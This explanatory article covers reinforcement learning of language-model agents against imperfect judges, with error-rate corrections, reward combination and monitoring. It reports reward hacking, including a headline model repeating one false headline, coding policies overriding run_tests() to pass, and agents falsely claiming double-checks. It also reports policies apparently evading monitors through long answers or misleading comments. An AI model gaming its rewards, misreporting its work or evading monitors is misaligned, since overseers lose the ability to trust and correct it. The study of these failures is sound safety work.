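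The team also replaced the tests with a judge that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model finished at 0.869, not far below the result with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The team did only one training run per judge, and the judges differed in more than one way, so the experiment can't show that precision alone made the difference.

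### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, they can try to undo the effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each reward with

$$\hat{r}=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.1, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. A right attempt then gets 1 on average and a wrong one gets 0. The method needs both rates, and it magnifies any error in them when $J$ is small.

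The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, here 0.2. It gives a passed attempt a weight of 0.2 and a failed one a weight of −0.8. The average weight is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$ for a right attempt and $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$ for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less likely and, on average, neither reinforces nor penalizes right ones.

Either correction has to replace the advantages, not the rewards, because GRPO cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

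In one test, the check rejected right answers at a rate that depended on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on these noisy rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

The gains were smaller with natural errors. The table shows average accuracy on the same benchmarks when a rule checks the final answer, when a judge does, and when a small language model re-examines a sample of the answers the rule rejected.

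| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule | 31.6% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Judge | 27.0% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule, with rechecking | 30.1% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Rule, with rechecking and forward correction | 33.7% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Accepting the rechecked answers directly made all three models slightly worse than training with the rule alone, perhaps because the rechecking model also accepted some wrong answers. Using the rechecks only to estimate how often the rule was wrong, and correcting for those errors, improved on the rule by about two points. The correction also changes how GRPO scales its updates, which may account for part of the gain.

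### Where the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi try to reconcile studies that seem to conflict. At one extreme, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. At the other, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou found that random errors lowered scores by up to 30.7 points.

The training set-up may explain some of the gap. El Mansouri and colleagues kept the drift penalty and trained for a fixed time, whereas "rate, not fate" assumes no penalty and unlimited time. Reward errors weaken the push away from the starting model but not the penalty's pull back towards it. The two therefore balance at a lower accuracy, and longer training won't close the gap.

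How much error GRPO tolerates also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, even though $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Qwen models may make noisy rewards look better than they are. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards and improved its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one suggestion is that Qwen had already seen the test problems.

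Researchers also disagree about which error is more important to avoid. Rad and colleagues recommend checking $J$ first and consider false positives worse when $J$ is equal. Gupta and Joshi contrast this with advice to put precision first, which they attribute to Plesner and colleagues. But Plesner and colleagues say their experiment can't settle the question, because their way of adding errors gives GRPO the same distribution of advantages when the false positive and false negative rates are swapped.

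*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* studied different errors from Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), although their titles also seem to conflict. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model itself had produced, so training rewarded the model each time it repeated one of those mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

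None of these experiments trained an agent that works over many steps, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verification errors affect the training of such agents. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. The arithmetic behind $J$ should also apply to agents, but the amount of error that Qwen tolerates on short Python problems may not.

### When graded scores are nearly tied

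$J$ applies to pass-or-fail rewards. With RULER's graded scores, the risk is judge errors between nearly tied scores, because GRPO gives 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

If the judge's scores vary at random by about 0.05 from call to call, the judge would rank two attempts with true scores of 0.91 and 0.90 in the wrong order 44% of the time. GRPO would still reinforce one and discourage the other as strongly as if the gap were large.

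Let $v$ be the standard deviation of the attempts' true quality within a group, and $\tau$ that of the judge's random error. In a large group, the correlation between the advantages and true quality is

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2+\tau^2}}$$

The table uses a $\tau$ of 0.05. The last column is the share of the variance in the advantages that comes from the judge's error.

| Spread of true quality, $v$ | Correlation with true quality | Share due to error |
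|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 96% |

As the inbox assistant improves, its attempts become more alike, and the lower rows of the table apply. The judge is as accurate as before, but most of the score differences GRPO learns from now come from the judge's errors.

Dr. GRPO limits the damage from misordered near-ties because they barely change the policy, though it doesn't make their order more reliable. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth has a similar effect, since 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 all become 0.9 and the differences disappear. But rounding also enlarges some small differences, such as when 0.86 and 0.84 become 0.9 and 0.8.

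A developer can also score each group several times and average the results. Reducing a random error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 independent scorings, which is rarely practical. Each scoring also needs to present the group in a different order, because averaging won't otherwise remove a preference for the first position.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose a quarter of the inbox assistant's attempts succeed, and two judges each pass 80% of the successful ones. The first judge also passes a random 10% of the failures. The second also passes every failure in which the assistant claims to have double-checked the answer, and these make up 10% of the failures. Both judges have a $J$ of 0.7 before training.

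With the first judge, every kind of failure earns 0.1 on average, well below the 0.8 that a success earns. The judge may reward a wrong date in one group and a missed email in the next, but it rewards neither often enough for the model to learn to make that mistake regularly. Over many groups, most of the effects of these errors cancel out, though the errors slow training and some of their effect remains when training ends.

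With the second judge, a failure that claims a double-check earns 1, which is more than the average success earns. GRPO therefore makes the false claim more common, which raises the judge's false-positive rate (FPR). Once 80% of failures include the claim, the FPR equals the TPR and $J$ is zero, even though the judge hasn't changed. Running the judge five times doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong verdict each time.

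The judges in *AgentRewardBench* made this second kind of error when they accepted agents' claims about filters and purchases. Measuring $J$ only before training would therefore overstate the judge's reliability. A developer needs to measure $J$ again on the trained agent's attempts, which are the most likely to contain whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

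## How training exploits a judge's weaknesses

If a judge consistently overrates some feature of an attempt, the policy can raise its reward without doing the task any better. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenPipe encountered it while training a model to write headlines for Hacker News.

### The same headline for every article

In his talk presenting ART·E, Corbitt said that the headline writer's reward came from a model he had trained on existing Hacker News posts and their upvote counts. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, the headlines improved, and he thought many of them looked like good titles. Around step 1,200, the reward suddenly jumped. The headline writer had stopped using the articles' content and was giving every article the title "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

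The reward model may have been right, since Corbitt agreed that such a headline would probably get upvotes. But nothing in the reward required the headline to match the article. As with the word puzzle whose checker didn't count words, the reward curve looked good, and the problem was noticed only when someone read the outputs. Corbitt added a second judge, a language model that checked whether the headline claimed anything the article didn't support. He says this worked very well.

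Under GRPO, adding such a check after a model has collapsed might have no effect. If every attempt at an article has the same false headline, the second judge lowers all their scores equally, so every advantage is zero. The developer would then have to restart from an earlier version of the model that still writes different headlines.

### How an error spreads

The policy doesn't have to search for errors in the judge. Its attempts vary at random, so sooner or later some of them contain a feature that the judge overrates. For example, the inbox assistant's judge might give slightly higher scores to answers that mention how many emails the assistant read. If a share $x$ of all attempts has this feature, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one of them with probability

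$$1-(1-x)^G$$

| Share of attempts with the feature | Groups of eight that contain it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

While a feature that the judge overrates is rare, most groups don't contain it, so training seldom reinforces it. When one attempt in a group of eight has the feature and all eight are otherwise equally good, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, however small the judge's error. The feature then becomes slightly more common, so more groups contain it and it spreads faster. Once every attempt has it, it no longer affects the advantages, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it.

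This would produce a long period of little change followed by a sudden jump, as in the headline run. It also suggests that small errors do most of their harm late in training. Once every attempt finds the landing time, GRPO can magnify a slightly higher score for mentioning the number of emails, just as it can magnify a small bonus for fewer turns.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

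The headline model's output was obviously absurd, but exploitation is harder to see when a judge applies a rubric to long, plausible answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this exploitation with a second set of judges that had no influence on training.

The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. One language model, the training verifier, judged which rubric criteria each answer met. The weighted share of criteria met was the proxy reward, which training tries to raise. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. Their verdicts served as a gold reward, a more trusted measure that was not used in training. Any gap between the two rewards therefore had to come from the judges.

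In each subject, the team did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected.

| Subject and verifier | Agreement with outside judges before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
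| Medical, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent recent gains were false credit. The verifier's 83% agreement rate before training was a poor indicator of this problem. Its errors already leaned towards acceptance: it wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

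With the weak verifier, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose much less and then flattened. With the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close together. If the share of false credits had risen only because the policy had run out of real improvements, leaving the judge's ordinary mistakes to make up more of what was new, the proxy reward should have levelled off with the weak verifier.

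The medical runs had a similar result on HealthBench. With the weak verifier, the policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the policy scored 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. *Rubrics as Rewards* also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so its gains might also shrink in a longer run.

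A larger policy didn't help. When the team repeated the weak medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the share of false credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run, but the same pattern at three sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The mistakes that training found

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the verifier gave each of 53,447 false credits, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented and use a criterion that requires the inbox assistant to give the landing time and name the day.

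| Mistake | Share | Example of an answer wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the time but not the day |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says the colleague will be back for dinner on Friday |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Gives Friday's departure time |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have learned to trigger familiar kinds of mistake more often. GPT-5.4 was also one of the outside judges, so the count would leave out any mistakes that it and the verifiers both make.

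Verifiers can be much worse on difficult criteria than their overall agreement suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. The judges' balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which they correctly accept and correctly reject, ranged from about 56% to 85%, which corresponds to a $J$ between 0.11 and 0.70. A policy that has already met the easy criteria can gain further reward only on the difficult ones, where the judge is least reliable.

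### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside judges compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. After medical training with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

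The judges also scored particular qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Only completeness improved.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. The team classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. With these weights, a policy that failed every criterion in the second group would lose less than 9% of the available reward on average.

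During training, the policy shifted toward what the weights rewarded. The share of "contains something" criteria that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. For the flight question, a rubric of this kind would reward the assistant for reciting the whole itinerary, because one of the details might earn credit and the rest would barely lower the score. These are correlations, and the team didn't retrain the policy with different weights to see whether the problem went away.

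The strong verifier reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained policy beat the original model only 37.6% of the time when the judges had no rubric.

HealthBench scores would not have revealed this problem, because 76.1% of the weight in the benchmark's criteria also rewards answers for including something. The strong medical run's HealthBench score kept rising, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to those questions as well. Those judges are language models too, and may penalize long answers more than a patient or doctor would. That bias could explain much of the drop in conciseness, but it is a weaker explanation for the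 drop in factual correctness.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

With a natural judge, researchers can't be sure which bias a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, calculates the training reward as

$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b$$

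An ordinary rubric judge supplies $r_{\text{clean}}$. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bonus is $\alpha$, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean reward acts as the gold reward, although its judge may also have biases.

The team tested four features: particular words, a particular layout, blessings and explicit self-praise. For each feature, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical answers. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy reward climbed while the clean reward stalled or fell. The policy didn't learn to use blessings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers rarely appeared in a group.

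The six policies began exploiting their bonuses at very different times. Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the step at which the two rewards have diverged and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. They relate this step to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
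|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both datasets, a higher odds ratio goes with an earlier start. The team attributes this to GRPO reinforcing everything in a successful answer, so a feature that tends to accompany success becomes more common before the policy exploits the bonus itself. In this way, the inbox assistant could learn to mention how many emails it read if its more thorough attempts happened to include the number. However, six runs are not much evidence, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common each feature was at the start of training, which should also affect how soon the policy finds it.

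How fast a feature spreads after that seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. The feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps in every run except one, where the feature was the layout. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained model succeeded 66% of the time with the layout and at least 95% of the time with the other three.

Changing the bonus size $\alpha$ to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to this second stage, in which the layout still took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the layout, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also cancel much of the effect of the bonus's size. Halving a judge's bias may therefore delay hacking without slowing it much once it begins.

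### What hacking costs, and what other judges miss

The team also measured how well the policies still did their tasks. It tested those trained on VerInstruct with IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and those trained on HealthBench with HealthBench itself.

| Reward | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Without an added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
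| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for blessings | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On IFBench, every policy that learned to exploit its bonus ended up worse than the untrained model. On both datasets, self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage, so a run that looks fine for 400 steps can still end badly.

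A general test scored by another judge might not reveal this. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 on ArenaHard, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without an added bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ArenaHard judge rewards some of the same features. Using a judge that reasons before scoring may not be enough either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that training against such judges can produce outputs that mislead other judges too.

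### Agents that never try the safer behaviour

The models in these experiments were trained to write single replies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents that act step by step in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden one that reflects a safety goal. The problem here comes from a goal that the visible reward leaves out, rather than from a judge's error, and it can happen with a hand-written reward as easily as with an automatic one.

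In several puzzles, leading models earned high visible rewards while failing the hidden goal, even without training on those puzzles. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They were capable enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled into it before coming across the safe one. Prompting the agent to explore, giving it a longer history, assigning credit more precisely to individual steps and encouraging more varied actions all failed.

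A method that learns from an agent's own attempts can reinforce only what the agent tries. When a safe attempt appears, training won't favour it unless it earns a higher visible reward than the others. Suppose the inbox assistant finds landing times fastest by opening every recent message, which marks them all as read. A reward for correct and quick answers would reinforce this, and the user could no longer tell which emails were new. In principle, a judge that reads the whole trajectory could notice such a side effect without being told to look for it, but the judges in *AgentRewardBench* were very poor at spotting side effects.

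A high score on the hidden goal can also be misleading. In a puzzle that tests whether the agent accepts interruption, some agents with high hidden scores had misunderstood the environment and behaved safely by accident. The study hasn't shown that its findings carry over to agents that use tools or write code, although those agents are also limited in what they can learn from their own attempts.

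### Whether a judge should read the agent's reasoning

A judge that reads only the final answer can't distinguish a landing time the agent found from one it guessed. In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues therefore also show the judge the agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning an agent often writes out before it acts or answers. They argue that training then strengthens the agent's ability to reason, instead of fitting the agent to surface features of the final answer.

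But the policy also writes the reasoning, so training can shape it to raise the judge's score. If a judge rewards careful work, GRPO reinforces whatever the judge takes for careful work, which could include a claim to have compared two emails when the assistant opened only one. The judges in *AgentRewardBench* accepted this kind of claim even though the agents hadn't trained against them.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its early guidelines for training its most advanced models. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes the cheating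 easier to detect. If a judge penalised the model for writing this, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving it out and cheating anyway.

The evidence doesn't show that exposing the reasoning is always disastrous. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, found that including the reasoning in the reward can make agents more capable and better behaved when the optimisation pressure is low. OpenAI later accidentally showed graders the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. The company's analysis presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis, including that evidence.

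Another difference is that ArenaRL is meant to produce better travel plans and research reports, while OpenAI wants to be able to catch misbehaviour in very capable models. ArenaRL's comparison with pointwise scoring doesn't isolate the effect of letting the judge read the agent's reasoning. For an agent like the inbox assistant, the judge could read only the tool calls and the tools' replies. These would show whether the assistant opened the airline's email, which is most of what a judge needs to know about the process. The agent could still add pointless searches to look thorough, but it couldn't invent the tools' replies.

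Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good to the judge. GRPO still reinforces the reasoning that came before a high-scoring answer, along with the rest of the attempt. RULER's judge reads any reasoning left in the messages, so a developer decides whether to hide it when storing the trajectories.

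## Combining rewards, monitoring training and auditing the result

When Corbitt's headline-writing model began generating headlines with made-up news, he added a second judge that compared each headline with its article. Whether a second check like this helps depends on how the software combines its result with the first score.

### Sums, weights and gates

Suppose a judge gives four attempts at the flight question scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. A program then compares each landing time with the reference answer. Only the second and third attempts pass, although the first is polished and the third is clumsy. The table shows the advantages if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

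| Reward | First (fails) | Second (passes) | Third (passes) | Fourth (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.15 | 0.82 | −0.82 | −1.15 |
| Judge + 0.2 × check | 0.78 | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.41 |
| Judge + check | −0.26 | 1.28 | 0.43 | −1.45 |
| Judge × check | −0.84 | 1.61 | 0.08 | −0.84 |

With a weight of 0.2, the first attempt earns 0.9 against a group mean of 0.65, so GRPO reinforces its wrong answer and discourages the right answer in the third attempt. With a weight of 1, the mean rises to 1.05 and the first attempt falls below it. Since half the attempts pass, a weight of $w$ raises the mean by $w/2$, and the first attempt is below the mean only if $w$ is more than 0.7.

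Even a weight of 1 doesn't always stop GRPO from reinforcing a wrong answer. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to a polished wrong answer and 0.1 to each of the other three attempts, one of which is right. The rewards are then 0.9, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1. GRPO still reinforces the polished wrong answer because its reward is above the mean of 0.55.

Multiplying the check's result by the judge's score gives every failing attempt 0, the lowest possible reward, so a failing attempt can never be above the mean. But a correct answer with a low score from the judge also gets a low reward. The third attempt's advantage is only 0.08, and it would be negative if the judge had given that attempt 0.2. A developer can mostly avoid this by giving a failing attempt 0 and a passing one 1 plus the judge's score. The advantages then become −0.97, 1.29, 0.66 and −0.97, and the judge's score only affects the ranking among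 attempts that pass.

Normalising the two scores separately before adding them, as GDPO does with rubric items, is not always safe. In this group it gives 0.15, 1.82, 0.18 and −2.15, so the first attempt is still slightly reinforced.

A gate also removes the judge's signal when every attempt fails. This stops GRPO from reinforcing the best of the failed attempts, but on a hard task the agent may lose its only reward for partial progress.

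### When a check should gate

A check should gate the reward if it tests something every good attempt must get right and it rarely rejects good attempts by mistake. Comparing a landing time with a reliable reference answer meets both conditions. A count of searches should only contribute a small term, because a thorough attempt may need several. The rule-based checks in *AgentRewardBench* rejected 44% of the successful attempts, so using them as a gate would take away all the reward for those attempts.

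Hugging Face's *Rubrics* describes ready-made versions of these combinations in OpenEnv, a library for building training environments. OpenEnv calls any piece of scoring code a "rubric". One component adds weighted scores, and another returns 0 if a score is below a threshold. A third runs checks in order and stops at the first 0, so a program that doesn't compile never reaches a slow test or a paid judge.

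To make compilation a requirement, the developer has to put the compilation gate in front of the whole weighted sum. In one of the documentation's examples, the gate is inside the sum and controls only its own share of 0.2, so code that doesn't compile and passes no tests can still earn 0.3 for tidy spacing.

RULER lets the developer choose how to combine the rewards. If the developer's program has already given an attempt a reward, RULER saves it as "independent_reward" before storing the judge's score. OpenPipe's example then adds the two. If the original reward is a pass-or-fail check scored 1 or 0, this is the weight-1 sum in the table, and a developer who wants a gate has to multiply instead. The developer can also run a check after judging and add its result to the score. OpenPipe says such combinations are not usually necessary, which is reasonable only when the judge can find everything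 that matters in the transcript.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate design to train a model to write its own tools. An output gets no reward if it lacks readable code or a description of the tool's inputs. If both are present but disagree, the design halves the judge's score. It also keeps the judge's score separate from the test results and gives it its own weight.

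*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) combines a program that checks whether replies follow explicit instructions with a reward model that penalises replies that pass the check but are poor. The team set the penalty threshold for each prompt at the average score of eight replies from a much larger model. For its 8-billion-parameter model, this worked better than the alternatives it tried, including length penalties and a judge that scored replies from 1 to 10.

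*VeriGate* (2026), which combines a check of the final result with scores for individual reasoning steps, provides some direct evidence for gating. Using the check as a gate was more effective than adding the final result to every step's score with weights up to 1.

### A coding environment with a loophole

If a check has a flaw, making the reward conditional on passing it only strengthens the incentive to exploit that flaw. A developer can add a monitor, a second detector that looks for cheating. *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, compares several monitors and several ways to respond when they flag an attempt.

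The project trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems, using 16 attempts per problem for 200 steps. A correct solution earned 3 points, and the right format earned 0.5. To test a solution, the software called `run_tests()`, a function named in the prompt. But a solution could define its own `run_tests()`, which replaced the real one, so a wrong program could earn full marks by including a test that never failed.

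Before training, the model did this or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The trained models exploited it in 79% of evaluation samples. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. The evaluation used different names for the test function, so the models had not just memorised one name.

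The project tried two responses to a flagged attempt, a penalty and screening. The penalty subtracted 3 points, which cancelled the reward for a correct solution. Screening removed the attempt from the group, so it had no effect on the update. The project ran training three times for each combination of monitor and response.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, using the real tests | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
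| Probe | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The project also made the perfect monitor less accurate by reversing some of its verdicts. With the monitor at 90% accuracy, hacking averaged 15% across the three penalty runs, because one of them learned the exploit. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

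Penalties probably worked better because screening does not discourage cheating. Even a perfect monitor flagged only wrong solutions that replaced the tests. Correct solutions that also replaced them kept their full reward, so replacing the tests became more common.

With the perfect monitor, both the penalty and screening produced models that coded better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. The project's author has no firm explanation for this. Less accurate monitors harmed coding ability because they also penalised or removed honest solutions. At the same monitor accuracy, coding accuracy was 2.3 points higher with screening than with the penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

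Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a monitor would stop the hacking. The judge was right only about half the time during training, yet it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks and suppressed hacking. It also flagged so many honest solutions that the model learned less programming. The probe was 80% accurate in the penalty runs but did better than the artificial monitor with 90% accuracy.

The project also tested inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole is wanted, then removing that instruction afterwards. If this works, the model associates cheating with the instruction and stops when it is gone. Without the instruction, some models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that reduced cheating the most also harmed coding ability the most.

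### How large the penalty has to be

The failed run with the 90% accurate monitor shows why a penalty equal to the reward may be too small. A hack that the monitor catches earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure in the right format. A hack that it misses earns 3.5. The average is

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

The penalty cancels the extra reward for the hacks it catches but leaves them no worse off than an ordinary failure. Hacking therefore earns more on average than failing honestly, because some hacks go undetected. If one hack in a group of 16 goes undetected and the other 15 attempts each earn 0.5, that hack gets an advantage of 3.87.

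If the monitor catches a share $\rho$ of the hacks, a penalty $P$ makes hacking worse on average than an unflagged honest failure only if

$$P>\frac{3}{\rho}$$

At 90%, the penalty has to be more than 3.33. Raising it to 4 lowers the average reward for a hack to −0.10. But a correct solution that the monitor flags by mistake then earns −0.5, less than an honest failure, so a larger penalty is safe only if false alarms are rare.

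Smaller penalties can work when honest solutions can earn the model more reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle that the model could either solve or bypass by changing the files that defined and tested it. The training reward depended on whether the test passed. The team counted hacks with a separate check of the original puzzle, which they kept out of training.

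Most models didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated more than 96% of the time after reinforcement learning when the team had first trained it on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each brought the cheating rate below 20%, although cheating still earned more than failing. Honest solutions earned the full 1 point, and this model could often find them, which probably explains why the results differed from those of the LeetCode runs.

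Changing the prompt also reduced hacking but did more harm than the penalties. A strict instruction not to touch the tests reduced the rate of genuine solutions to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting lowered that rate early in training, but it partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with almost no hacking and genuine solutions about 78% of the time.

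In this puzzle, the monitor could be an ordinary program, because every hack changed a file and comparing it with the original would reveal the change. Where a program can check the evidence directly, a developer should use that check before using a judge. For example, a program can check the inbox assistant's tool calls to determine whether it opened the email it cites.

### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

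Once a monitor's verdict affects training, the policy can get more reward by evading detection. This applies to screening as well as to penalties, because screening removes the hacks the monitor detects and leaves only the ones it misses to be reinforced.

In the *Steering RL Training* runs that learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose. Too few runs learned to hack to prove that they were evading the monitor, but one screening run suggests how evasion might happen. The monitor, Claude Haiku, was less accurate on long answers, and in this run the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens. It then flagged nearly everything, and almost all the attempts it didn't flag were hacks. Because few attempts were left in each batch, those hacks dominated the updates.

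In a run with the probe, later answers contained more code comments, some of which misdescribed the code. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this difference by comparing early and late answers. Nobody has tested whether the comments caused the probe's errors.

A developer who trains on a monitor's outputs needs a second detector that does not influence training. If the two detectors' results increasingly diverge, the policy may be learning to evade the monitor. Repeated training runs are also important because the same intervention often stopped reward hacking completely in one run and failed in another.

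### Auditing the trained agent

The main safeguard is a fixed set of test tasks, scored by something other than the training judge. For the inbox assistant, the developer could test saved versions of the agent throughout training on 200 questions with known answers. If the training reward rises while the test score falls, the agent is probably exploiting the judge. At 80% accuracy, 200 questions give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small decline could easily be due to chance. The test also misses behavior it doesn't score, such as an assistant marking the user's unread emails as read while answering every question correctly.

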